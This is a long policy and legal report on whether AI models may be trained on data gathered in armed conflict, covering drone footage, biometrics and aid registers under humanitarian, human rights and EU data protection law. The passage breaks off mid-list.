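# Ethical limits on training AI systems with data gathered in armed conflict

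## What data is gathered in war and how a model is trained on it

Armed forces, defence companies, aid agencies and human rights groups hold large collections of material from recent wars, including drone video, intercepted phone calls, fingerprints and lists of the dead. Some of them now train artificial intelligence (AI) models on this material, and others are considering proposals to do so. The decision may fall to a defence official with a request from a drone manufacturer, an aid agency's data officer or a university ethics board. In each case, the dataset already exists, nobody can undo the war that produced it, and the decision-maker must judge whether a developer should be allowed to train a model on it.

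In this report, conflict data means any record made in or about an armed conflict, whether by a soldier, a contractor, a nurse or a bystander. This is wider than the usual military term, "battlefield data". *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) defines battlefield data as data from within or about the fighting, which covers terrain, weather, troop movements, supply lines, weapon performance and non-combatants. A ration list from a refugee camp barely fits that definition, if at all, but a developer can still train a model on it. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers on many examples until it performs a task, such as finding trucks in a picture.

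### The main kinds of conflict data

Drone video probably makes up the largest share by volume. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that pools the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of it by December 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Armies record most of this footage, but others hold it too. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) describes a US company, Enabled Intelligence, that offers half a million hours of labelled footage for AI training. Ukraine has also opened a closed training platform to British companies, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Drone video shows soldiers of both sides, sometimes in their last seconds, and civilians who live under the flight path. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains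 AI* mentions a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Satellite images come mostly from governments and commercial operators. A person takes up a pixel or two in them at most, but a house, a car and a daily routine can be quite visible.

Intelligence units collect intercepted communications, but militaries can also draw on text from their own side. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main streams of text that reach the Ukrainian military: Russian communications transcribed by software, Ukrainian soldiers' own chat messages, and reports that civilians send in through chatbots, sometimes at personal risk. Intercepting a soldier's call home also records whoever answers. According to press investigations in 2025, Israeli military intelligence has trained a language model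 on intercepted Palestinian communications.

Biometric records are body measurements that identify a person. Kot and colleagues note the growing use of face profiles, fingerprints and DNA samples in conflict zones. Armies and police collect this data at checkpoints, in detention and when they hire local staff. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan scanned the irises and fingerprints of detainees, job applicants and ordinary villagers. Most people in such databases had little practical choice about being included, and they can't change their irises if their data is compromised.

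Casualty and missing-person records come from hospitals, military medical services, forensic teams, the Red Cross and volunteer investigators. The Geneva Conventions require warring parties to record the enemy dead and wounded who fall into their hands and to pass the details on. The records also contain data about living relatives, who gave phone numbers, descriptions of scars or DNA samples in the hope of learning what happened to a family member.

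Aid agencies register the people they help. A typical entry lists names, ages, family ties and a location, and often includes a fingerprint or iris scan that the family gives to collect food or cash. Civilians' videos have no single collector. When a resident films a strike and posts the video, an archive, a prosecutor or a company can download it. The video may show neighbours, wounded strangers and children, and it usually records the voice of the person filming.

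### One clip, from the drone to the model and back

In an invented example, a reconnaissance quadcopter hovers over a village road for forty seconds. Its camera records a military truck, two soldiers standing beside it, and a woman pushing a bicycle past them. Near the end, one of the soldiers drops his rifle and raises his hands.

While the drone is recording, the danger is that its crew may call in a strike on the truck with the woman still next to it. This is an ordinary danger of war and would exist even if nobody ever trained a model. But the drone also stores the place, the time and a log of its own flight, so the clip already contains more information than the picture alone.

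The crew then uploads the clip. Techdirt's *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* (2026) describes Ukrainian crews uploading video of a strike for verification and a score, which depends on the points assigned to the target. The upload creates copies that can leak. One developer of drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that training footage could reveal areas of operation, tactics and targeting. He was concerned for his own side's troops, but a leak could also hurt the people on the road. The clip shows that the woman was near particular soldiers on a particular day, which may matter a great deal to whoever controls the village next, and it shows the second soldier's own commanders that he surrendered.

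Next someone selects frames. Forty seconds at 30 frames a second gives 1,200 frames, most of them near-duplicates. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025), a paper with a co-author from Ukraine's defence ministry, uses a test set of 18,421 frames from 119 videos found on Telegram, X and YouTube. The researchers looked for clips that showed two or more vehicles from changing angles. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that the ministry gives priority to footage with direct operational relevance. By either standard, the truck is the reason to keep the invented clip, though a second vehicle would make it more useful. The seconds in which a man surrenders are the obvious ones to cut. Cutting them does harm later, because the model cannot learn from them to recognise surrender.

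Annotation is the slow part. An annotator draws a box round each object of interest and attaches a label, from which the model will learn. Kostiv and colleagues' frames needed 58,897 boxes, and several people reviewed the work. They also tried labelling automatically with a general-purpose segmentation model, but it often outlined patches of background and missed small vehicles. So people still do much of this work, and not all of them are soldiers. CSIS reports that volunteers and private firms labelled footage for the Ukrainian ministry to common standards. In Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025), a Syrian asylum seeker describes separating cars from people, roads and buildings in satellite images, pixel by pixel. As the title suggests, such workers may not know what the finished model is for.

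The list of permitted labels limits which distinctions a model can learn. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 1,700 drone images with seven labels: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. With these labels, an annotator must either mark a civilian woman with a bicycle as a "soldier" or leave her unlabeled as part of the background. A soldier with his hands up gets the same label as one holding a rifle. This is a small academic dataset and does not show what armies use internally, but it shows how labeling can erase a distinction on which a life depends before any training starts.

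During training, the software shows the model a frame, compares the model's boxes and labels with the annotator's, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Shuvo and colleagues trained each version of their detector in about an hour on one graphics processor, using a public cloud service, so computing power is hardly an obstacle for anyone who has the labelled images. In a field guide to machine learning datasets, Ciston (2025) compares a model to a very complex formula and says that traces of the training data stay embedded in it, whatever its next use. Deleting the clip afterwards does not remove it from the model. In some cases an outsider can even recover a training example from the model, an effect known as memorisation.

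Developers hold back two portions of the data from training. They use validation data to tune the model and test data, which is not used in training or tuning, to measure the finished version. The results often include precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. On images that imitated haze and motion blur, Shuvo and colleagues measured a precision of 0.624 and a recall of 0.555. More than a third of the detections were wrong in some way, and the model missed over four in ten objects.

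These detection scores treat mistaking a bush for a tank and mistaking a woman for a soldier as the same error. Worse, if the annotator labelled the woman a soldier, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. A better test set helps. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian team keeps a separate validation set of deliberately hard cases, such as a tank that appears in different colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. Developers could build a similar set for people who are surrendering, wounded or simply not soldiers, but someone would have to collect the frames and someone else would have to insist that the set be built.

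Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a system trained on its data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 percent is a recall figure, and the announcement includes no figure for false alarms. The ministry names two common uses. A drone can steer itself over the last stretch to a target that an operator has chosen, or it can enter an assigned area, find a target and act on "mission logic". Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the decision to attack rests with the operator, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that finds its own target unless someone approves each attack. Either way, most of the people now at risk never appeared in the training footage.

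The deployed drone also records footage, which is used to retrain the model because older footage becomes outdated. CEPA, another Washington research institute, gives the example of Russian tanks fitted with cages and improvised armour, which a model trained on older images may not recognise as tanks. When a new type of aerial weapon appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors, needs about a week to gather enough sound to retrain its model. Rapid retraining keeps a model accurate, but it can also reinforce errors. If a crew uploads a mistaken strike and the reviewers accept the target as a soldier, the mistake becomes a new training example.

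### Acting on data and training on it

An analyst can use a forty-second clip of a truck to mark its position on a map and send a patrol, or a developer can add the clip to a training set. The clip loses most of its value to the analyst once the truck drives off. In training, nobody is looking for the people in the clip, but footage of each person contributes slightly to the model's general ability, which outlasts the operation and possibly the war.

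Biometric data illustrates the difference between operational use and training. An army that stores a man's face so that a checkpoint camera can match it is using the data operationally, however long it keeps the file. Training occurs when a developer uses his photograph to adjust the parameters of a face recognition model, which makes the model work better on other people's faces.

The reasons that justify looking at the clip do not carry over to training a model on it, even though training singles nobody out and is often milder for the person filmed. A commander can say that finding the truck was urgent and that no other means was available. Urgency is a much weaker argument for a model that a company will finish next year, sell to another army and perhaps adapt for border control. Nor is there an obvious point at which training ends and someone can check the outcome against the justification.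 Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* stresses that anyone's personal data could help train a lethal system without that person ever learning of it. Training also changes what armies choose to record. Kot and colleagues discuss "data creep", the tendency to collect more as the ability to analyse data grows. For example, an army has a reason to keep an hour of footage of an empty road if a model can train on it, even if the footage would not be worth a person's time to watch.

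There is a serious argument for training on battlefield data. Kot and colleagues hold that complex data from real battles makes military AI more robust and reliable and may improve human control over it. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that problems with the quality, availability and bias of data can lead to harmful outcomes, including violations of international law. If armies are going to field these models anyway, keeping the woman with the bicycle out of the training data protects her privacy but makes the next person in her position less safe. I can't think of a general rule that resolves this conflict.

 

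### The legal terms

Three bodies of law bear on a case like this. Data protection law governs personal data, which is information about a living person who is identified or can be identified. Even if nobody knows the woman's name, the clip is personal data about her if the coordinates, the date and the house behind her would let someone work out who she is. Data about the dead is generally not covered (the European Union's data protection regulation, for instance, does not apply to it), but data about the sister who gave a DNA sample to find a missing brother is.

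International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, chiefly through the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. It binds every party to the conflict, including non-state armed groups. Its central rule is that fighters may attack other fighters and military objects but not civilians. It also protects anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, this means a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is left defenceless by wounds or sickness, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The soldier on the road was a lawful target when the clip began and hors de combat when it ended, but a model trained only with the label "soldier" cannot distinguish these two states.

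Human rights law protects individuals mainly against states, in peace and in war, through treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The rights to life and privacy matter most here, and war changes how they apply.

Whether a developer may train on a given set of conflict data then depends on six tests:

1. Applicable law. Which of these bodies of law cover the dataset and the people who want to use it, and does a defence exemption, a clause that takes military or national security activity outside a law, remove some of the protection?
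2. Purpose. Someone collected the data for a reason, such as finding a truck or feeding a family. Is training a model compatible with that reason?
3. Consent. Did the people in the data agree to this use? If nobody could have asked them, as on the village road, what can stand in for their agreement?
4. How the data was obtained. Did anyone get it by theft, coercion or abuse, and does the provenance (the record of who collected it, how, under what authority, and who has held it since) allow anyone to tell?
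5. Technical protection. What do measures such as blurring, delay or a closed training platform actually protect, and who remains exposed in spite of them?
6. Later use of the model. What could its owner, or the next owner, do with the model once it exists, and who would be able to stop them?

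## Which laws apply to training on conflict data

Which laws apply to training on the forty-second clip from the village road depends largely on who does the training. If the Ukrainian army trains a detector on it, humanitarian law and human rights law apply and the European Union's data protection law does not. If a company in Munich trains the same detector, EU data protection law very probably does apply, and humanitarian law applies to the company mainly through the army it works for. A decision-maker should therefore first establish what kind of body is training the model, which state's law it works under and what the model is for. The dataset matters too, because some of the people in it, such as prisoners or residents of occupied territory, may have special protection.

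The next step is to check which treaties the trainer's state has ratified. The four Geneva Conventions bind every state. Additional Protocol I, which contains most of the rules on targeting, binds only those that joined it. Ukraine and Russia have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not.

Companies do not sign treaties, and Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* warns that it is getting harder to tell which companies' conduct the law of war governs. It also points out a risk to their staff, since civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and providing satellite services for a specific attack may count as doing so. Ordinary training seems too remote to count, because the harm depends on many later decisions by other people. A contractor who retrains a model at a brigade's headquarters for the next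 morning's assault has a much weaker claim to protection.

### Constant care as a data protection rule

Humanitarian law has no article on data protection, so lawyers have to argue from more general duties. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the most promising rule in humanitarian law for regulating data in war is the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I. Under this duty, armed forces must always take care to spare civilians and civilian objects in their military operations. Lubin makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, which summarises his chapter in a 2024 book on big data and war.

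Lubin asks whether the duty of constant care is customary law, which binds even states outside the Protocol, and answers "definitively yes". He cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's Kupreškić judgment, which found that no state appeared to contest the duty, and a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which extends it to civil wars. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war who wrote for the same book, calls the customary status "an open question". He adds that even if the duty covers all military operations, what it means in a concrete situation is uncertain. Lubin says he shares these concerns, which is hard to reconcile with "definitively". The Kupreškić judgment also gives his argument limited support, because it concerned an attack on a Bosnian village and the judges had no reason to consider what constant care might require for an army's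 databases.

Lubin follows another scholar, Eric Jensen, in applying the duty to every activity connected to combat. This includes intelligence gathering, data collection and data management, whether soldiers, contractors or a civilian agency do the work. To decide particular cases, he proposes a "proximity test" based on how closely the handling of information relates to combat objectives. He says the duty applies continuously, including in peacetime, so the test also has to deal with data that someone collected for a peaceful reason and an army later found useful.

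Retraining a drone's detector on last week's footage from the same front easily passes this test. An aid agency's ration list is far from combat, but it becomes close when an army asks for it to predict where people will gather, even though the list itself has not changed. A university's collection of labelled tank pictures could pass or fail. Lubin admits that the test is subjective and that data passes through many hands. Training adds a further difficulty because one training run contributes a little to each of thousands of attacks, and the test doesn't specify how to count those contributions.

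Lubin's fourth question is what harm the duty should prevent, and his case for protecting privacy depends mostly on the answer. He argues that the duty covers loss of privacy and anonymity as well as death, injury and damage. He relies on Article 58 of the Protocol, which refers to "dangers" to civilians, and on a 1970 General Assembly resolution that called on armed forces to spare civilians the "ravages of war". A sceptic can reply that the diplomats of 1970 had physical destruction in mind, such as burnt villages, and that "dangers" may mean only physical ones. The wording allows Lubin's reading but does not require it. Consistent practice by armed forces could settle the matter, but they publish very little about how they treat civilians' data.

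To decide the last question, whether there was a breach, he proposes weighing the rights at risk, the importance of the military activity and the available alternatives. His example is an occupying army that collects extensive personal data from civilians but neglects basic cybersecurity, so that a foreseeable leak harms them.

The most persuasive part of Lubin's argument concerns "targeting banks", the cards that armies prepare in advance on possible targets. Each card lists the target's coordinates, its military value, sensitive sites nearby and a rough estimate of civilian harm. Armies have to keep checking the cards, because a weapons store may since have become a kindergarten. Lubin sees this duty as an early data protection rule, close to the EU requirement that personal data be accurate and up to date. He asks why humanitarian law, if it already contains one such principle, should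 not contain the others, such as purpose limitation.

One answer is that accuracy has a special place in the law of targeting because a wrong target card kills people, and the same reason applies to training labels. An annotator who labels a civilian woman with a bicycle a "soldier" makes the same kind of mistake as an officer who leaves a kindergarten on a target list. That reason applies much less to how long an army keeps the footage of her or whether she would have agreed to its use. A decision-maker can therefore rely on the duty of constant care with some confidence when asking whether a targeting model's training data is accurate, current and tested on civilians. The argument that the duty also protects privacy is credible, but an army's lawyers could reasonably reject it.

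The claim about accuracy also has support beyond Article 57(1). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duties to verify targets and to limit civilian harm presuppose that an attacker can foresee how a system will perform. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

### Prisoners, occupied territory and new weapons

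Prisoners of war have firmer protection. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the state holding them to protect them at all times against insults and public curiosity. The ICRC's 2020 commentary applies this to photographs, videos and interrogation recordings that could identify a prisoner. It counts anyone not directly involved in handling the prisoners as "public", including other members of the same armed forces. On that reading, an army that sends identifiable interrogation videos to an annotation company breaks the rule before any training starts. Training inside the detention service on recordings without faces, names or recognisable voices is much easier to defend, provided that the model does not reproduce memorised details that identify a prisoner.

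A soldier's protection against public curiosity begins when he falls into the enemy's power. Lawyers could argue about whether the man on the road with his hands up under a drone has reached that point, since the nearest enemy soldier may be kilometres away. He is hors de combat either way, although that status protects his life but not his image. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in enemy hands in similar words. The law does not recognise prisoners of war in civil wars, so the nearest rule is the ban on outrages upon personal dignity in Article 3, which all four Conventions share.

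An occupying power controls checkpoints, registries and often phone networks, so it can collect far more data than a passing army can. Article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations requires it to respect the laws already in force, including any data protection law, unless something absolutely prevents it. The Fourth Geneva Convention also allows the occupier to take control and security measures that the war makes necessary. Scanning faces at a checkpoint may fit that description. Training a commercial product on those faces is much harder to justify, because security in the territory does not depend on it.

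Privacy International cites Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose face recognition Israeli soldiers used in Gaza, including at checkpoints on roads Palestinians were fleeing along. It says the technology was developed and enhanced with data from Palestinian society, but the newspaper report it quotes covers the scanning of faces and does not establish that the company trained on them. Israel denies that it occupies Gaza, so it would dispute whether the rules on occupation apply, as well as the facts. A ministry that wants to buy such a system should ask the supplier where its training images came from.

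Property law would give residents more protection if it applied to their data. The Hague Regulations forbid an occupier to confiscate private property, but Privacy International notes that lawyers have not settled whether personal data is property. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object", which determines whether the rule against attacking civilian objects covers it. Both questions also matter for data on captured phones and servers.

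Weapons review is the one procedure in humanitarian law that takes place while a system is in development. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lubin wants this review to include the duty of constant care and human rights impact assessments from the design phase of an AI project. Privacy International thinks it is unclear whether the existing review rules are sufficient for data-driven systems.

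Under Article 36, a reviewer has to judge the weapon's use, so training data matters as evidence of how the weapon will behave. A dataset whose only label for people is "soldier" should worry the reviewer. But if an army obtained the images by abusing prisoners and the finished weapon is accurate, nothing in the article clearly requires the reviewer to object. Some systems may not be reviewed at all. Software that steers a munition is part of a weapon, but a model that transcribes phone calls for analysts probably is not, even if the analysts pick targets from the transcripts. If an army retrains a system often, the version in the field may no longer be the one the lawyers examined.

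### Human rights law in wartime and abroad

The International Court of Justice has confirmed that human rights treaties continue to apply during armed conflict. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar effect. Lawyers test an interference for legality (a sufficiently clear law authorises it), necessity (the state could not reach a legitimate aim with less intrusion) and proportionality (the gain justifies what the person loses).

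For the village clip, legality depends on whether a published rule allows the army to keep reconnaissance video and reuse it for training. Many armies would struggle to cite one. Necessity depends on the model. A truck detector needs pictures of trucks, perhaps with passers-by as counterexamples, but not the woman's face or the coordinates of her house. Proportionality is harder to judge because the people who benefit from a more accurate detector, including other civilians, are not the people in the clip.

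Privacy International concludes that the processing of personal data by autonomous weapons currently fails all three tests. That conclusion is too broad, because the tests apply to a particular measure under a particular law. But the state has to show that its measure passes, and an army that has published nothing about its training data has not shown this.

War loosens these limits. In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may derogate from the right to privacy, meaning that it formally suspends part of that right, as far as the situation strictly requires. Ukraine gave notice of a derogation in 2022. A derogation can cover quick retraining of a detector during an offensive, but it is hard to see how it could cover a model that a company plans to export after the war.

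The law is also less clear when the people filmed are abroad. The European Convention protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which extends abroad when the state controls territory or holds someone. In a case about the 2008 war in Georgia, the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2021 to apply the Convention to the active hostilities. In 2025 it took a wider view of jurisdiction in a case about Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Neither case concerned the use of video to train AI. European case law on bulk interception may be more useful, since it treats a search that a state carries out on its own territory as an interference covered by the Convention, even when the communications are foreigners'. If the same reasoning applies to video, an ally that copies Ukrainian footage to its own servers can't argue that the Convention doesn't apply because the people filmed live elsewhere.

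These treaties apply to companies mostly through domestic law. A state that hires a company to train its model still has its own obligations, so a defence ministry should write them into the contract.

### What the defence exemptions remove

Data protection law is much more detailed than the law discussed above and has regulators to enforce it, so a defence exemption removes a lot of protection. Privacy International argues that national data protection laws often exclude defence, that recent European AI laws contain a similar blanket exclusion, and that personal data for autonomous weapons therefore sits in a "regulatory vacuum". UNIDIR researchers Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément take a different view in *Bytes and Battles* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. They argue that security and defence can justify restricting the EU's data protection rules only when the restrictions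 are necessary and proportionate, and that each use needs its own justification. They also note that case-by-case exceptions fit badly with AI developers' demand for bulk data.

The disagreement largely disappears because each side cites a different article of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Privacy International cites Article 2(2), which excludes certain activities from the regulation altogether, including activities outside the scope of EU law and member states' work under the common foreign and security policy. Afina and Grand-Clément cite Article 23, which lets lawmakers restrict some rights and duties of people and bodies to whom the regulation does apply.

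An Austrian parliamentary committee investigating political influence over a security agency published the full name of a witness, an undercover police investigator who had asked for anonymity. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply* (2024), the GDPR does not apply to state authorities when they process data in an activity intended to safeguard national security, and the data protection regulator has no authority over that processing. But the committee's inquiry did not appear to be such an activity, even though its subject was a security agency, so the GDPR applied. National security could still justify limiting GDPR rights and obligations, but only through a legislative measure, and nothing in the file showed that the committee had relied on one.

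An EU army that trains a model for its own country's defence can therefore probably rely on Article 2, and it then need not meet the GDPR's necessity test. Privacy International is right about such an army, although it cites the clause on foreign and security policy, while the Court dealt with national security under the clause on activities outside EU law. Afina and Grand-Clément state their rule too broadly when they apply it to states in general. The Austrian case also suggests that the exemption doesn't cover everything an army does. A military hospital that trains a general diagnostic model on patient files would have to explain why the exemption applies.

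Companies, universities and most charities are in a different position. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court limits the national security exclusion to purely governmental activity, so EU data protection law still applies if, for example, a private company first collected the data. She relies on a 2020 judgment about national measures that impose obligations on private companies, so applying it to a defence contractor is an inference, though a reasonable one. Article 23 would then be the contractor's only route to an exemption. It is stricter than "case by case" suggests, because a legislature has to pass the restriction first and a company can't weigh the interests and exempt itself. Even then, the article mainly covers matters such as notice and access, and the contractor still needs a legal basis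 for the training and has to keep the data secure.

Vogiatzoglou also writes that AI systems escape EU data protection law if they process only data about people outside the EU. This is wrong for a trainer based in the EU, and the mistake is serious for conflict data because nearly everyone in it lives outside the EU. Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the people in the data are, so the woman on the Ukrainian road has rights against the company in Munich.

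Privacy International's account of Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, shows the limits of such rights in practice. Clearview collected images of faces from the internet without asking permission, which regulators in Italy, Greece, France, Germany and Austria, among others, found unlawful. These findings did not keep its system out of the war in Ukraine. Clearview offered the service free to Ukraine's defence ministry and advertised that it held 2 billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte.

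Britain handles this differently, which matters for the British firms that train on Ukraine's closed platform. The UK's version of the regulation, in *Article 2 Material scope*, expressly covers activities that fell outside EU law before Brexit, so it applies to defence processing. A separate exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018 then lifts particular duties where national security or defence requires it, which is closer to what Afina and Grand-Clément describe.

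The EU's AI Act has a wider exemption. Under Article 2(3), as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces it, the Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army, a private contractor or any other type of entity. Vogiatzoglou thinks that this conflicts with the Court's case law, but the text stands until someone brings a case. The exemption matters particularly for conflict data because developers of purely military models are exempt from Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to deal with the origin of their training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection.

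The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Afina and Grand-Clément note that a military system comes within the Act when someone uses it even temporarily for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes. A company that might one day sell its drone detector to a border agency should therefore document its data from the beginning, because reconstructing the provenance of a million frames later will be very hard.

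The third European text is the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius. Privacy International cites Article 3(2) for the defence exclusion, but the exclusion is in Article 3(4), which unconditionally puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention. Article 3(2) frees states from applying the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still comply with international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, international law still covers defence uses of AI, and the convention covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, but international law would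 cover defence uses of AI even without it.

The convention's reach also depends on ratification. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Israel, Canada and Japan as having signed but not ratified it.

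Some law still applies, so "vacuum" is the wrong word for the law as a whole. Privacy International's own claim that weapons data fails the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality only makes sense if human rights law applies. Armies do escape the detailed data protection rules and the regulator, so the woman on the road has nowhere to complain. The GDPR still mostly applies to private developers training AI in the EU, and a contractor who says that "defence is exempt" should have to cite the article that exempts it.

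### The UN process

The United Nations has begun to discuss military AI but has not produced a binding rule on training data. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI for sustainable development, which recognised that data is fundamental to AI. Afina and Grand-Clément point out that neither that text nor the UN's other work on data governance at the time focused on military uses. Resolution 80/58 later provided for states, companies and campaigners to discuss military AI in informal exchanges, which can set an agenda but cannot create obligations. The UN convened these exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

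The clearest proposal on data came from Human Rights Watch, whose briefing for the exchanges asked states to ensure that systems contributing to the use of force do not rely on data gathered in breach of human rights or other international law, or on unreliable or inappropriate data. It also wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted this and other safeguards. If states adopted it, the data proposal would close the gap in weapons review, because an army would have to reject even an accurate model if its training images were obtained through abuse.

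States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Privacy International says those talks do not sufficiently address how developers acquire and protect training data. Developers who need an answer this year will have to rely on existing law, which the table sorts by who is training the system.

### Which rules reach which trainer

| Trainer | Humanitarian law | Human rights law | Data protection law | AI-specific law in Europe |
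|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army at war, training its own model | Applies in full, including Article 13 on prisoners. Constant care supports accurate data and, more doubtfully, privacy. Weapons review binds parties to Protocol I. | Applies, with looser limits after a derogation. Its reach over people abroad during active fighting is unsettled. | An EU army is probably outside the GDPR for national defence. A British army is inside the UK regime, with a defence exemption. | Exclusively military systems fall outside the AI Act, and national defence falls outside the Council of Europe convention. |
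| Contractor | Reaches staff whose work is closely tied to the fighting. The army that adopts the weapon must review it. | Binds the state that hires the contractor, and the contractor through domestic law. | The GDPR probably applies to an EU company, and any restriction needs legislation. | The AI Act applies as soon as the system has a non-military use. |
| Foreign ally outside the fighting | Weapons review covers what the ally adopts. Constant care depends on how close the training is to combat. | Probably applies to processing on the ally's own territory. | The ally's own law applies, with separate answers for its army and its companies. | The same exemptions apply within the EU. |
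| Aid agency | Few direct duties on data, but the agency's records can become military data if an army obtains them. | Binds states. Agencies follow it mostly as policy. | The GDPR applies to an EU charity, including when it hands data to an army. UN agencies and the ICRC follow their own rules because of their legal immunities. | The AI Act applies to civilian systems in the EU. |
| University | Rarely applies, unless the research serves a particular military operation. | Public universities may have duties as state bodies. | The GDPR applies in the EU, with some allowances for research. | Research before a system's release is outside the AI Act, and mostly outside the convention. |

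## Whether the new purpose fits the one the data was collected for

A family registers with an aid agency to get food, and two years later a developer asks for the register to train a model. Even if the law allows this, the agency still has to decide whether the new use is close enough to the reason the family gave the data. The GDPR includes a rule called purpose limitation, which bars organisations from using data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. Aid organisations, including some that the GDPR does not cover, have also written this rule into their own codes, along with a compatibility test that is useful to anyone who holds conflict data.

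### What aid agencies require of themselves

The fullest guidance is the ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, now in its third edition. In its second chapter, *Basic principles of data protection*, Marelli (2024) tells organisations to set specific purposes when they collect data, such as providing food, treating patients or reuniting families, and to consider possible later uses so that they can be open about them. For example, an agency that expects to build a forecasting model can say so when it registers families, which is much easier than finding them all again later.

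The Handbook is advice, but the ICRC's own staff work under binding rules, which it adopted in 2015 and last revised in 2025, according to its description of its data protection framework. (The article numbers below come from an undated copy, and the latest revision may have changed them.) Most other large agencies share one text, the Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), endorsed by the committee that coordinates the UN's aid agencies with the main charities. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* explains that OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, revised its own guidelines in January 2025 to match that text and a 2024 UN privacy policy. The inter-agency principles include "Defined Purpose, Necessity and Proportionality", according to the Migration Data Portal.

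Necessity and data minimisation limit what an agency may collect and use. Marelli warns against surveys with several hundred fields, and asks agencies to separate what is "nice to know" from what they need to know. Developers tend to want every field, because they can't tell in advance which ones will improve a model. An agency that takes minimisation seriously would give them the smallest set of fields that might work, test the result, and add more only if the model performs badly.

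Retention rules are harder to reconcile with training. Marelli recommends a fixed period for each kind of data, such as three months or a year, followed by a review. If the agency then deletes the data, it must delete every copy and take reasonable steps to ensure that outside recipients do too. But traces of the data may remain in a trained model. If an agency has promised families that it will delete their records, it can't be sure of keeping that promise after training a model on identifiable records unless it is also prepared to destroy the model. It would have the same difficulty honoring the rights to erasure and objection in Articles 10 and 11 of the ICRC's rules.

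Article 17 requires ICRC staff to assess the impact on the people in the data before any processing that carries specific risks for them, though in an emergency they may do this afterwards. Training a model is hardly ever that urgent, so the exception should rarely apply. At a 2026 workshop recorded in ICRC and IFRC's *Data Protection as a Pillar of Humanitarian Accountability* (2026), Charo Solanes of the Spanish Red Cross argued that a proper assessment forces an organisation to identify risks before they materialise.

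Marelli treats a new use of data as incompatible with the original purpose if it conflicts with the duty to "do no harm". This duty covers more than privacy, and he extends protection to information that identifies nobody. In one of his examples, an organisation reveals how many people are in a group fleeing violence and publishes aerial images of the area, and an armed group uses this information to find them and take reprisals.

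These rules are good, but the Data Responsibility Working Group admits that agencies often apply them inconsistently and that many have too little time, skill or equipment to do better.

### One register, three proposals

Marelli's test for whether a new use is compatible has six factors:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the situation in which the organisation collected the data, including what people could reasonably expect
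- the nature of the data
- the consequences for the people in it
- the safeguards
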